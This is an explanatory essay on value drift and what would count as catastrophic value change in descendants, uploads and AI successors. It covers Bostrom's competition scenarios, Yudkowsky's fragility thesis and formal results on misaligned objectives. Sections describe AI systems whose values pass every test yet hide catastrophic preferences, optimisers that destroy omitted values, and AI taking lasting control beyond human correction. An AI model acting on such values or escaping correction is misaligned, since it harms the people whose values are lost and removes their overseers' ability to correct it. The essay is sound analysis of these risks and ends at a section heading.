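# What counts as catastrophic value change in descendants and successor populations

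## What it means for a population's values to change

Each generation cares about somewhat different things from the one before it, and the people who live a few centuries from now will probably not share all of today's values. They may not be biological humans, since several writers expect minds that run on computers to hold most of the influence by then. Whoever holds that influence is a successor population. Value drift is change over time in what a person or a population cares about for its own sake, whether or not anyone chose the change. Philosophers, economists and students of the long-term future disagree about how much drift, and of what kind, would be a catastrophe, and whether trying to prevent it could turn out worse than the drift.

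In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) describes a society whose members are conscious, productive and very capable, but no longer have humour, love, games, art or friendship. They spend their time on repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal of some measure of economic output. Suppose, going a little beyond Bostrom, that this society is also rich and peaceful and that the workers like their work. Bostrom thinks a world of such workers would lack much of what gives life its value. Other people would first want to know how the change came about, or whether the workers would want to live differently.

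### Values, beliefs and behaviour

People can change how they live without changing their values. A town that stops hanging witches because it no longer believes in them has corrected a belief, and may hate sorcery as much as ever. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and Bostrom explains this without assuming a recent change in preferences. He says evolution gave humans a desire for sex and for rearing children, but no great desire for reproductive success as such. Values would change if humans evolved a direct desire for many descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control, which Bostrom thinks might happen in time if technology and society somehow froze in their present state.

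Philosophers distinguish terminal values, which are ends, from instrumental values, which are means to something else. Only a change in terminal values counts as value change here. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) applies the distinction to boredom in *Value is Fragile*. Humans want novelty for its own sake. A mind that sought novelty only as a means would try new things until it found a good enough option, then repeat that option indefinitely. During the search, an observer might not be able to tell this mind from a human one, so behaviour is an unreliable guide to values.

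### Individual change and aggregate drift

A population's values can change even if no member's values do. Suppose one person in a hundred belongs to a sect that doubles in size every generation, while the number of outsiders stays level and nobody converts in either direction. After seven generations the sect has 128 members for every 99 outsiders, and its values steer most of what the population does. This is aggregate drift, a change in the values that steer a whole population's resources, and it can happen simply because some groups grow faster than others. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control and sees high fertility as a divine blessing. In his figures, the average Hutterite woman has nine children. But a sect's values can also change as it grows. A reader commenting on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* suggests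 that the Amish and the Mennonites might rediscover liberal values long before they outnumbered other groups.

Adults apparently change their minds less than one might think. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, using panels in which the same people answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. They compared two models. In the updating model, people revise their views, so a new answer should persist into the next round. In the settled model, people have stable dispositions and should return to their old answer after an unusual one. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of 536 sets of answers and the updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Each panel spans only about four years, and many of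 the questions concern opinions and habits, which are at best a proxy for what people care about most. Still, if most adults keep the outlook they grew up with, a large shift over several decades must be due in good part to younger generations replacing older ones.

### What moves a population's values

The economist Robin Hanson attributes the outcome in any region of space and time to three things: the preferences of the actors who can influence it, their absolute and relative power, and the constraints that the universe imposes. A valley may lose its forest because the inhabitants stop caring about trees, because a timber company buys out the inhabitants who do care, or because the rains fail. Hanson supposes that people can mostly approve of changes caused by altered constraints, and that they have more reason to worry when preferences or power shift. He draws a similar contrast in a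 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. Old people find that the world has new houses, freeways and gadgets, which seems reasonable enough to them, and then that its culture has changed as well, apparently down to its deepest values.

Hanson also names seven influences on how values change. One of them, inertia, slows change because values move less the more closely they are tied to entrenched systems. For example, Jeroen Willems (2022) recounts in *What is value lock-in?* that once Confucianism had won favour, every later Chinese dynasty embraced it until the last one fell in 1912, and it stayed popular even when the communist government suppressed it. Growth, in Hanson's sense, is civilisation's increasing influence over nearly everything. For instance, people's values did not affect the surface of the Moon until people could land there.

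Two further influences, competition and influence drift, redistribute power. Competition makes values more common when they help their holders win important contests. The Hutterites' view of children, for example, becomes more common when groups compete in population size. Influence drift redistributes power at random, as when a king dies childless and the crown passes to a cousin of another faith.

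Internal drift and culture drift change what people want. In internal drift, one person's values change over time, so a lawyer who wanted fame at thirty may care mainly about her grandchildren at sixty. In culture drift, many people's values move together. American attitudes to gay rights may be an example, since an earlier study by Vaisey and Kiley found that they were among the few attitudes adults revised during the survey period. Context, the last item on Hanson's list, covers background conditions such as technology, wealth and a stable sun, on which many of the other processes depend. For example, cheap contraception widened the gap in growth between groups that use it and groups that refuse it.

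### Who the successors might be

Children, the most familiar successors, inherit their parents' genes, a human brain, a language and a set of institutions, and they grow up among people who try to pass their values on. Those values have always been passed on imperfectly. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, points out that people die, cannot precisely determine the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that will reliably represent their goals after their deaths. The essay also raises the possibility that moral progress has depended on this imperfect inheritance, because new people consider old questions without their elders' commitments.

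Modified and uploaded humans would start much closer to us. Bostrom describes making an upload by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices, mapping the neurons and their connections in detail, and running the result on a powerful computer. If the procedure worked, the upload would begin with all the original person's memories, tastes and values. It would not inherit the biological limits that keep human minds roughly as they are. Uploads could copy themselves at once, with no childhood, so their population might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, the sect in the earlier example would need a week to become the majority. Forethought adds that digital people could edit their own preferences precisely, and that biological people might eventually do so too, by changing their brains. A zealot, for example, could use such edits to make his faith permanently immune to doubt.

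An artificial mind inherits only what its makers put into it, by design or through training. This might include a great deal of human culture or almost none, and might differ from what the makers intended. Hanson expects the earliest such minds to have fairly human-like values because they will fill roles that humans once filled, or similar ones. He thinks the larger risk is that values will drift after close human oversight ends. Bostrom holds that what a mind is made of makes no basic moral difference, but that a world of machines would be worthless if none of them were conscious, because nobody would be there to enjoy its wealth. These questions could quickly come to matter on a large scale. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median estimate of ten years between the first digital mind and the point at which digital minds collectively have the welfare capacity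 of a trillion humans.

### Singletons and lock-in

Arguments about whether anyone could halt value drift rely on the concept of a singleton. Bostrom (2005) defines this in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

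Lock-in is harder to define. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Value lock-in* describes a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses probabilities instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) The paper counts a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. This definition has the advantage of covering a case that Forethought discusses, in which rulers could change their society's values but never do. A definition that requires impossibility would exclude that society, even though its future is almost entirely settled.

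A singleton does not necessarily cause lock-in, since a world republic could revise its aims at every election. Lock-in can also occur without a singleton. Finnveden and colleagues would count it as lock-in if independent groups sent waves of settlers into space in different directions and global coordination became permanently infeasible as a result.

### Catastrophic by what standard

Writers on this subject often speak of existential catastrophe, an event that drastically and permanently reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This definition doesn't specify how to measure value, and there are at least four ways to do so, which lead to different conclusions about the contented workers.

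By the values most people hold today, the workers' world is a terrible loss. Present values are an awkward standard, though, because almost nobody wishes the values of two centuries ago had stayed in force, and people then were presumably just as sure of theirs. We could instead use the values we would hold on reflection, with better information and time to think. We might conclude that friendship and play matter only for the satisfaction they bring, in which case the workers have lost little, or we might conclude the opposite. By the workers' own values there is nothing to regret, but this standard is very lenient, since a universe full of paperclips would be good by the values of a machine that valued only paperclips. There may also be an objective fact about what is worth having, and both we and the workers could be wrong about it.

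It is disputed whether the reflective and objective standards have any content. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sets out six possibilities. In the first two, there are facts about what everyone should value, but the possibilities differ in how far intelligent beings end up following those facts. In the third, there are only facts about the right way to turn a muddle of drives and intuitions into consistent preferences, so different people can correctly arrive at different values. In the fourth, there are no such facts, but each person's reflection still settles on a definite answer. In the fifth, reflection diverges, so the result can depend on the order in which someone met the arguments, or on whether they drank coffee first. This possibility is more troubling for anyone who wants to judge a distant future by our considered values. In the sixth, there are no normative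 facts at all, even about what is rational.

It is also unclear who "we" are. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that some of his friends would happily accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky regards as the loss of nearly everything. The two sides might agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He adds that a person's values may shift after reading a book or falling in love, so even one person's values are not a fixed standard. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is more hopeful, writing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that on many theories the objectively valuable things just are the ones we would want if we were ideally reflective. On those theories, the two standards agree.

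### Five positions

Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, so a future that did not inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. Bostrom worries most about unchecked competition, which could favour agents that have dropped everything we care about. He argues that if evolution does tend that way, only a singleton could prevent it. Hanson regards value drift as normal, though possibly lamentable, and thinks that we cannot stop it at present and should not take great risks to try. Another approach judges a change more by how it happens than by how large it is. It asks whether the change is endorsed, meaning that those who undergo it, or their predecessors, would approve of it on informed reflection. Some writers, including Bentham's Bulldog, think that successors very unlike us could still create a good future, perhaps a better one than humans would if they kept control.

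## The view that small changes in values can lose almost everything

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky welcomes a future galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects no human could follow, and he thinks we will get one if things go well. He thinks this requires an inheritance from us that includes both our morals and our "metamorals", the standards by which we revise our morals. Without it, he expects something dull and pointless, such as a universe full of paperclips.

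Yudkowsky argues from imaginary minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom settles into endless repetition. Another mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody conscious is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He thinks several such omissions would each destroy the worth of the future, though many others would not. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most, and adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three. So even on his view, successors could differ from us in many ways and still do well, provided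 they kept the essential qualities.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent successor would have no reason to restore a value it lacked. A paperclip-maximising machine, for example, does not regard its goal as a mistake. A good telescope might correct our descendants' false belief about the stars, but if they had lost the capacity for boredom, no instrument could show them that they ought to feel it.

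### How steeply worth falls with distance

We can picture the disagreement as one about the shape of a curve. The horizontal axis shows how far the values that steer the future are from ours, and the vertical axis shows how much that future is worth as a share of the best we could have had. Suppose that over the next thousand years values move a tenth of the way from ours to those of the paperclip machine. If worth falls in a straight line, the future keeps 90 per cent of its value. If worth halves with every hundredth of the distance, the future keeps less than a thousandth of its value, so even moderate drift is a catastrophe.

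Yudkowsky seems to believe that small changes in values can sharply reduce the value of the future. Carlsmith quotes his remark that if you took an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly.

A single curve is a simplification, because the direction of a change matters as well as its size. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a description of our values. This is about the smallest change one can make to the description, and it produces the worst possible outcome. But small changes usually have small effects, as the note also says. If the ideal share of land to leave wild is 50 per cent, and a share x is worth 1 − (x − 0.5)², then successors who aim for 60 per cent lose only a hundredth of the value. According to the note,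 a non-trivial fraction of the errors an AI might plausibly end up with would probably be catastrophic, and a non-trivial fraction would probably turn out well.

### Why the curve might be steep

The main general argument for a steep curve relies on a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. Two slightly different sets of values may agree fairly well about the options that people ordinarily face. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of options, where the agreement may break down. If it does, we have no evidence of how good the best possible outcome by the slightly wrong values is by the right ones, so we should expect it to be about as worthless as a random arrangement of matter.

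Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end far apart. Under nearly all moral theories, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Alexander suggests that taking utilitarianism to its extreme would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while taking religious morality to its extreme would mean having everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith doesn't think the analogy makes the argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the theories stop agreeing.

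The argument assumes that someone will optimise the future extremely hard. This assumption matters less when values are far apart, since someone who pursues either human happiness or paperclips, even half-heartedly, will produce very little of the other. It matters more when values are similar. A utilitarian who wants the highest average welfare and one who wants the greatest total would both be glad to cure malaria, but they disagree about whether to fill the galaxy with people whose lives are only just worth living. Our successors may never optimise anything so thoroughly. They might get nearly everything they want from a small share of the available resources, or they might follow rules that limit what they do in pursuit of a goal.

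Whether value is fragile is a separate question from whether people would agree after reflection. Value could be fragile even if most people would reach the same values after enough thought, in which case their present differences would do little harm. People might also reach different values and still find each other's ideal worlds quite good. An ordinary difference between grandparents and grandchildren threatens nearly everything only if they would still disagree after reflection and their final values would lead to very different worlds. Successors may also not reflect at all. A machine might fill the universe with paperclips even though it would have chosen a different goal if it had thought for longer.

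Many people feel that value would be safer in a world with many powers than in a world with one, even if none of those powers shared their values, but it is hard to say why. Powerful agents might bargain their way to a single combined goal and then act as one agent. Or they might divide up the universe, so that one fills its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins, which is no better for someone who cares about none of these. Having more powers improves the odds that one of them shares your values, but not by much if the match has to be exact. The prospects are better if the powers respect one another's independence and leave room for weaker groups to live as they like. Agents who must constantly trade and argue with one another may also create something healthier than agents who each control their own territory, but this does not yet explain why the result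 would be good for people with no power.

### Whether the argument condemns other humans

Carlsmith points out that the argument, as stated, puts no limit on which differences in values are dangerous, so it may imply that many humans' values are dangerous too, not just those of machines. Classical utilitarians, for example, might on reflection split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each of which would regard the others' ideal universe as a waste. Egoists' values differ even more, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

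Carlsmith also considers why Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI systems would end up with bad goals. They expect the first such minds to have many competing drives, and each mind's final goals to depend on the details of how it resolves the conflicts between them. They also argue that experience corrects false beliefs about the world but does not correct goals in the same way. Carlsmith asks which part of this explanation does not apply to humans.

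He thinks that plenty of humans, given complete control of the future, would create a far better one than a future filled with paperclips, and he does not conclude that we should distrust everyone. But anyone who agrees with him must think that the value of the future falls fairly slowly as values vary within the human range, and then needs a reason to think it falls steeply beyond that range. Shared bodies, brains and upbringings might be that reason. If so, our biological descendants would have an advantage over artificial minds. Uploads would start with much of the same advantage but might lose it by editing themselves.

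### What happens to a value that nobody counts

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the worry about omissions mathematically. A human cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The human gives a robot an objective that leaves out at least one attribute, and the robot changes the world to increase that objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes.

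The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall. The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually drives human utility below any given level. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers reward advertising revenue and the quality of users' engagement, but leave out the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

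Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition does not guarantee harm, because the omitted attribute may be acceptable even at its minimum. The condition also excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, although omitting an attribute can clearly do harm in those cases too. Neth prefers the weaker assumption that the best feasible states usually contain at least some of what the objective omits. An optimiser that drives all the omitted attributes to their minimum will then miss those states, though we cannot infer by how much.

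Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, in amounts x and y. Neither amount can be negative, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, so each extra unit of a good uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The worth of the world is x + y, and the best world within the budget has about 3.32 of each good. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each and then passes to successors who care only about happiness.

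The table follows these successors as they push further. Its last column goes beyond Neth's example by multiplying the two goods, so that no amount of happiness can make up for a complete lack of beauty.

| State of the world | Happiness | Beauty | Worth if the goods add | Worth if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Successors use up the spare budget | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 10.75 |
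| Successors give up some beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Successors push to the limit | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |
| Best affordable world | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 11.04 |

Most of the damage comes at the end, when the successors give up two units of beauty to gain a quarter of a unit of happiness. Weaker optimisers who only used up the spare budget would leave the world better than they found it by either measure, even if they cared nothing for beauty, provided they did not destroy it for no gain. A legal minimum would also limit the damage. If the law protected at least 2 units of beauty, the successors would stop at the third row. If it protected 3 units, they would stop at the second, where the sum is within 1 per cent of the best possible. The result also depends on the starting point. Neth notes that a world with only 2 units of each good would gain slightly from the successors' full efforts,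 since its total would rise from 4 to 4.25.

If the values of the goods add together, losing beauty completely removes about 36 per cent of the possible value. That is a serious loss, but it leaves much more than "almost nothing of worth". For a single omission to ruin everything, the goods must work more like the last column, where each is necessary for the others to count. This seems plausible for consciousness, since it is hard to see what a discovery would be worth if nobody ever experienced anything. It seems less plausible for humour. People who disagree about the value of repeated bliss are in effect disagreeing about which column applies to boredom.

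In this example, forgetting a value does far more harm than misjudging its importance. If the successors care about both goods but count happiness double, they end up with about 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, and lose less than 3 per cent of the best possible sum. They would have to give happiness nineteen times the weight of beauty before they drove beauty to zero.

### Errors that pass every test

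An AI's values can also agree with human values almost everywhere and still lead to disaster. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who train an AI until its values are provably similar to human ones, then let it optimise the world. For a chosen level of human value, η (eta), below the best available, the AI's values are η-catastrophic if the expected human value ends up no higher than η as the AI's power to optimise grows without limit. The definition is demanding because this must hold from every starting point and for every method of optising. If η is the lowest human value of any available state, the paper calls the AI's values simply catastrophic.

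In the simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and training guarantees that the AI and humans disagree about no more than a certain fraction of them. If humans value some states more than others but regard none as perfect, an AI with catastrophic values can meet this guarantee even if only one disagreement is allowed. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible states. An AI rates three of them exactly as humans do but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. If the AI is powerful enough, it will choose the collision. Humans who regard several states as perfect are safer, because the AI would have to be wrong about all of those states as well.

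Their second model has a continuous range of possible worlds. Training can make any disagreement with human values beyond a small tolerance as rare as the researchers like, though not impossible. However strict the researchers are, catastrophic values that meet their standard always exist. One can construct them by copying the human values and adding a very thin spike in value at the world that humans like least, with some further adjustments. A test on randomly sampled worlds will almost never land on the spike, but a powerful optimiser will find it.

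A third model is closer to the example with happiness and beauty. The AI wants more of everything that humans want, but may trade one good for another at different rates than humans would. Cross and colleagues consider the states in which it is impossible to get more of one good without giving up some of another. They prove that η-catastrophic values exist exactly when humans value at least one of those states at η or less. For instance, a restaurant's AI that cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing.

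These theorems show that catastrophic errors exist, but not how likely they are. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the values with the spike as not particularly natural. They would like to estimate the probability by assuming that training favours simple values, but the estimate can be made as high or as low as one likes by changing the measure of simplicity. They recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose an action from some top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best one.

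In the first two models, the distance between two sets of values is how often they disagree. A stricter measure is the size of their largest disagreement. Suppose our successors' ratings of possible worlds never differ from ours by more than one point on a scale of 100. They rate their favourite world at least as highly as our favourite. Each of those two ratings is within one point of ours, so by our standards their favourite is at most two points worse than our own. A small change in values therefore loses little by the strict measure, but can lose a great deal by the lenient one. Unfortunately, ordinary life mostly gives us evidence about how often values disagree, not about how large the worst disagreement could be. We can see that our children agree with us about theft and kindness, but not whether they would agree with us about what to do with a galaxy.

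### The kind of error and the chance to correct it

Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, doubts that value is fragile in the way Yudkowsky suggests. As Carlsmith notes, she points out that his examples are all small differences of a particular kind, in which a mind lacks one component entirely. Grace compares this to describing a human face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. Someone writing a list might make that mistake, but a machine-learning system trained on many pictures makes different mistakes, and most of its imperfect faces still look very much like faces. She expects values learned this way to be much closer to ours, in the respects that matter, than values someone had tried to write down.

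Her point seems to apply even better to descendants than to machines, because children learn values from thousands of examples and from people who correct them, not from a list that might omit one. But if holding a particular value puts people at a disadvantage, competition might remove that value from the population and leave the rest.

Defenders of fragility reply that a typical machine-made face is the wrong test, because an optimiser would look for the image that scored highest for being face-like. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange patterns that no human would recognise. Grace's supporters answer that nobody uses face generators that way. So the disagreement is partly about how accurately future minds will have learned their values and partly about how they will act on them.

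Grace also questions whether AI systems with imperfect values would take control all at once and keep it for ever. If they gained influence gradually, and people could go on modifying them, the outcome would depend on whether the corrections kept pace with that influence. She thinks we might well recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, even if it was not the best one imaginable. On this view, whether value is fragile depends on who acts on the values and what can stop them. A committee with slightly wrong priorities does limited harm if it has to stand for election every few years, but a machine with the same priorities might do enormous harm if nobody could switch it off.

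Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in their model. If the robot can hold every attribute its objective omits at its present level, any gain on that objective is a real gain for the human. People can also replace the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most to them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome up to a point, provided the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. If people combine the two methods and choose the right attributes at each step, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

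However, the human in this model never changes. In a population whose values drift, the people who ought to correct the error may have drifted themselves. Successors who no longer cared about beauty would see nothing to correct when it began to disappear. Regular correction therefore protects a value only while somebody with influence still holds it, or would return to it on reflection.

### Very good futures as a narrow target

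William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a related view in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), arguing that very good futures are a narrow target. A civilisation could be rich, free and peaceful and still fall far short of what was possible because of a single moral mistake, such as failing to notice that the digital minds doing most of its work were suffering.

A target could be this narrow if the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as how well people's lives go, how many people there are, and how society treats minds unlike their own. A civilisation that scores 80 per cent on each of five factors would then achieve about a third of the possible value, and with ten factors about 11 per cent, even though no single score looks disastrous. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the same civilisation would achieve 80 per cent however many factors there were.

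One can accept that the target is narrow without accepting Yudkowsky's conclusion. A future with 11 per cent of the greatest possible value has lost most of what was possible, but it may still be far better than the world today if the greatest possible value is vast. Whether to call that a catastrophe depends on the baseline. A universe of paperclips, by contrast, is poor on almost any baseline.

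## The view that unchecked competition removes what we value

A population can lose its good values through aggregate drift if the people who hold them keep falling behind the people who don't, even if nobody makes a mistake or wants this to happen. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that we should not assume evolution will keep producing better things just because it has already turned simple cells into creatures with language and reason. Part of that record may be luck. If life died out early on 999 planets in every thousand, observers on the remaining planet would still look back on an unbroken history of progress. Even if past progress was almost inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue. Bostrom does not predict that evolution will take a bad turn, but he thinks we have no strong reason to rule it out.

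### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom's first scenario begins when engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts, later a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to run her life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so minds become more alike. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The economy might end up consisting of modules and vast colonies of them, none conscious.

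Companies are already complex entities of this kind. A company has no feelings apart from those of its staff and customers, and people close it without remorse when it no longer benefits anyone. Bostrom says that a world containing only such entities would in a sense be uninhabited. He admits that modules might work badly when separated, in which case the most efficient bundle might be about as complex as a human mind. But human minds may be efficient only within the limits of biological neurons, which would not apply to software.

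The second scenario leads to the society of conscious but joyless workers described earlier, because agents who stop to dance or talk get less done. Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they remain conscious and pursue things such as love, play and art for their own sake. He fears that both scenarios would eliminate them.

Play might survive if it were useful as a signal. People danced and joked long before modern prosperity, and one explanation is that such displays are hard to fake, so they reveal health, status or wealth, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Many displays in nature attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. There may also be more efficient ways to prove one's qualities. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Some extravagant displays are also not worth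 having, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

### Why the present may mislead us

Bostrom calls the gap between what people want and what would now maximise their number of descendants an evolutionary disequilibrium. This gap is part of why average income has risen for a long time. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and the population grows more slowly because people want few children and take years to raise them.

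With uploads, this could quickly reverse. At one doubling a day, a single upload would become more than a billion after a month. A government that guaranteed each of them a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Bostrom expects that if nothing limited copying, incomes would fall until hardly anyone could afford to make another copy. Few people could then afford time off either.

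In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi gives a further reason not to extrapolate from the present. Many inefficient practices survive today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But technology has been changing so fast that competition has had little time to remove practices that do badly at any one level of technology. If technology eventually stops changing, competition will have enough time to remove them.

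### How a small difference in growth becomes decisive

Eudaemonic agents could lose their resources to rivals and die out, or they could survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom thinks even the milder outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served a better purpose.

Suppose the eudaemonic agents hold 99 per cent of all resources and their holdings grow at a continuous rate of 2 per cent a year. Their rivals, who take no time off, hold 1 per cent and grow at 3 per cent. After t years, the eudaemonic agents have 99 × e^(−0.01t) times as much as their rivals. The two groups' holdings are equal when t is 100 × ln 99, or about 460 years. The table also shows what happens if total resources are fixed and the rivals keep the same one-point advantage in growth.

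| Years | Eudaemonic agents' share | Their holdings if both groups grow freely (start = 1) | Their holdings if the total is fixed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 250 | 89% | 148 | 0.90 |
| 460 | 50% | 9,900 | 0.50 |
| 700 | 8% | 1.2 million | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.45% | 485 million | 0.005 |

With free growth, the eudaemonic agents end up with a tiny share of the world but 485 million times what they started with. This is hard to see as a catastrophe if the rivals leave them alone and take nothing they could have used, since the eudaemonic agents would have been no richer without the rivals. Bostrom says that other kinds of agent could be beneficial on balance if they increased the total enough.

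If the total is fixed, every gain for one group is a loss for the other. The eudaemonic agents' holdings then shrink each year by 1 per cent multiplied by their rivals' share. At first they lose 0.01 per cent a year, which nobody would notice. The annual loss reaches 0.5 per cent by year 460 and almost 1 per cent towards the end. After a thousand years they have lost more than 99 per cent of what they had.

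Growth in space would resemble free growth at first and a fixed total later. Bostrom points out that even settlers who spread in all directions at the speed of light could not sustain exponential growth. They would fill a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of time, so its growth rate in year t would be about 3/t, or 2 per cent in year 150 and 0.3 per cent in year 1,000. If resources are spread evenly and the contest begins when the settlers set out, the eudaemonic agents' holdings would peak around year 500 and then shrink. Strictly enforced property rights could let them keep what they owned, but their more efficient rivals would still reach most unclaimed territory first.

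### Bans, taxes and free choice

Bostrom disputes the idea some people may have that fitter agents deserve to win. He argues that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than mammals, but that outcome would not be good.

One remedy is to stop unwanted types from arising. Uploads could avoid random mutations by checking every copy against the original. However, an upload might also become a joyless worker by growing up, learning, adding new abilities or meeting a persuasive idea. To exclude all these possibilities, a society might have to forbid experiment and enhancement, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would surely copy themselves many times and give up leisure if this helped them spread. He sees no way to remove these people from the population that is both practical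 and ethical. He does support narrower bans, such as one on building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

His preferred remedy is to change which way of life is more profitable. A government could do this by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. This would cost less than a ban, because people would still outsource the tasks where they gained most by it. Suppose the two groups are now equal in size, with the same growth rates as before. An annual tax of half a per cent on the rivals' holdings, paid to the eudaemonic agents, would make both groups grow at 2.5 per cent and keep their shares constant.

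A critic might ask why this needs a tax, since anyone who cares about art can spend their own money on it. Bostrom has three doubts about leaving the matter to free choice:

- Property rights may fail. Powerful rivals could seize what others own, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour, and nobody yet owns most of the cosmos.
- Eudaemonic agents may not stay eudaemonic. Whenever one of them, or one of their children, turns into a joyless worker, somebody has to change in the other direction to make up for it.
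- The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people might all want art to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so they all spend their money on other things. Art then disappears, though every one of them would have preferred to pay into a common fund.

### Why a local solution would fail

A country that introduced the tax would grow at 2.5 per cent a year. If a neighbour of equal size contained only joyless workers and grew at 3 per cent, the country would have less than 1 per cent of their combined resources after a thousand years. In Bostrom's terms, selection would re-emerge at a higher level, among countries instead of individuals. A government that foresaw this might drop its subsidies at once, so competition can change a society long before any rival overtakes it.

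Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to punish it for inefficiency. It could allow internal diversity and novelty, as long as it could step in when a development threatened its constitution. To keep control as it spread through space, it could give all settlers a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could also postpone settlement until it could do this reliably.

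He suggests that eudaemonic agents might instead survive an open war for resources, because the two types would probably not fight as two united armies. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents could join the winning side in return for lasting protection. But the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and creating it through war would waste resources.

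Bostrom says that even if competition does tend to eliminate eudaemonic agents, what we should do now is a separate question, because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Three conditions that could let humanity choose

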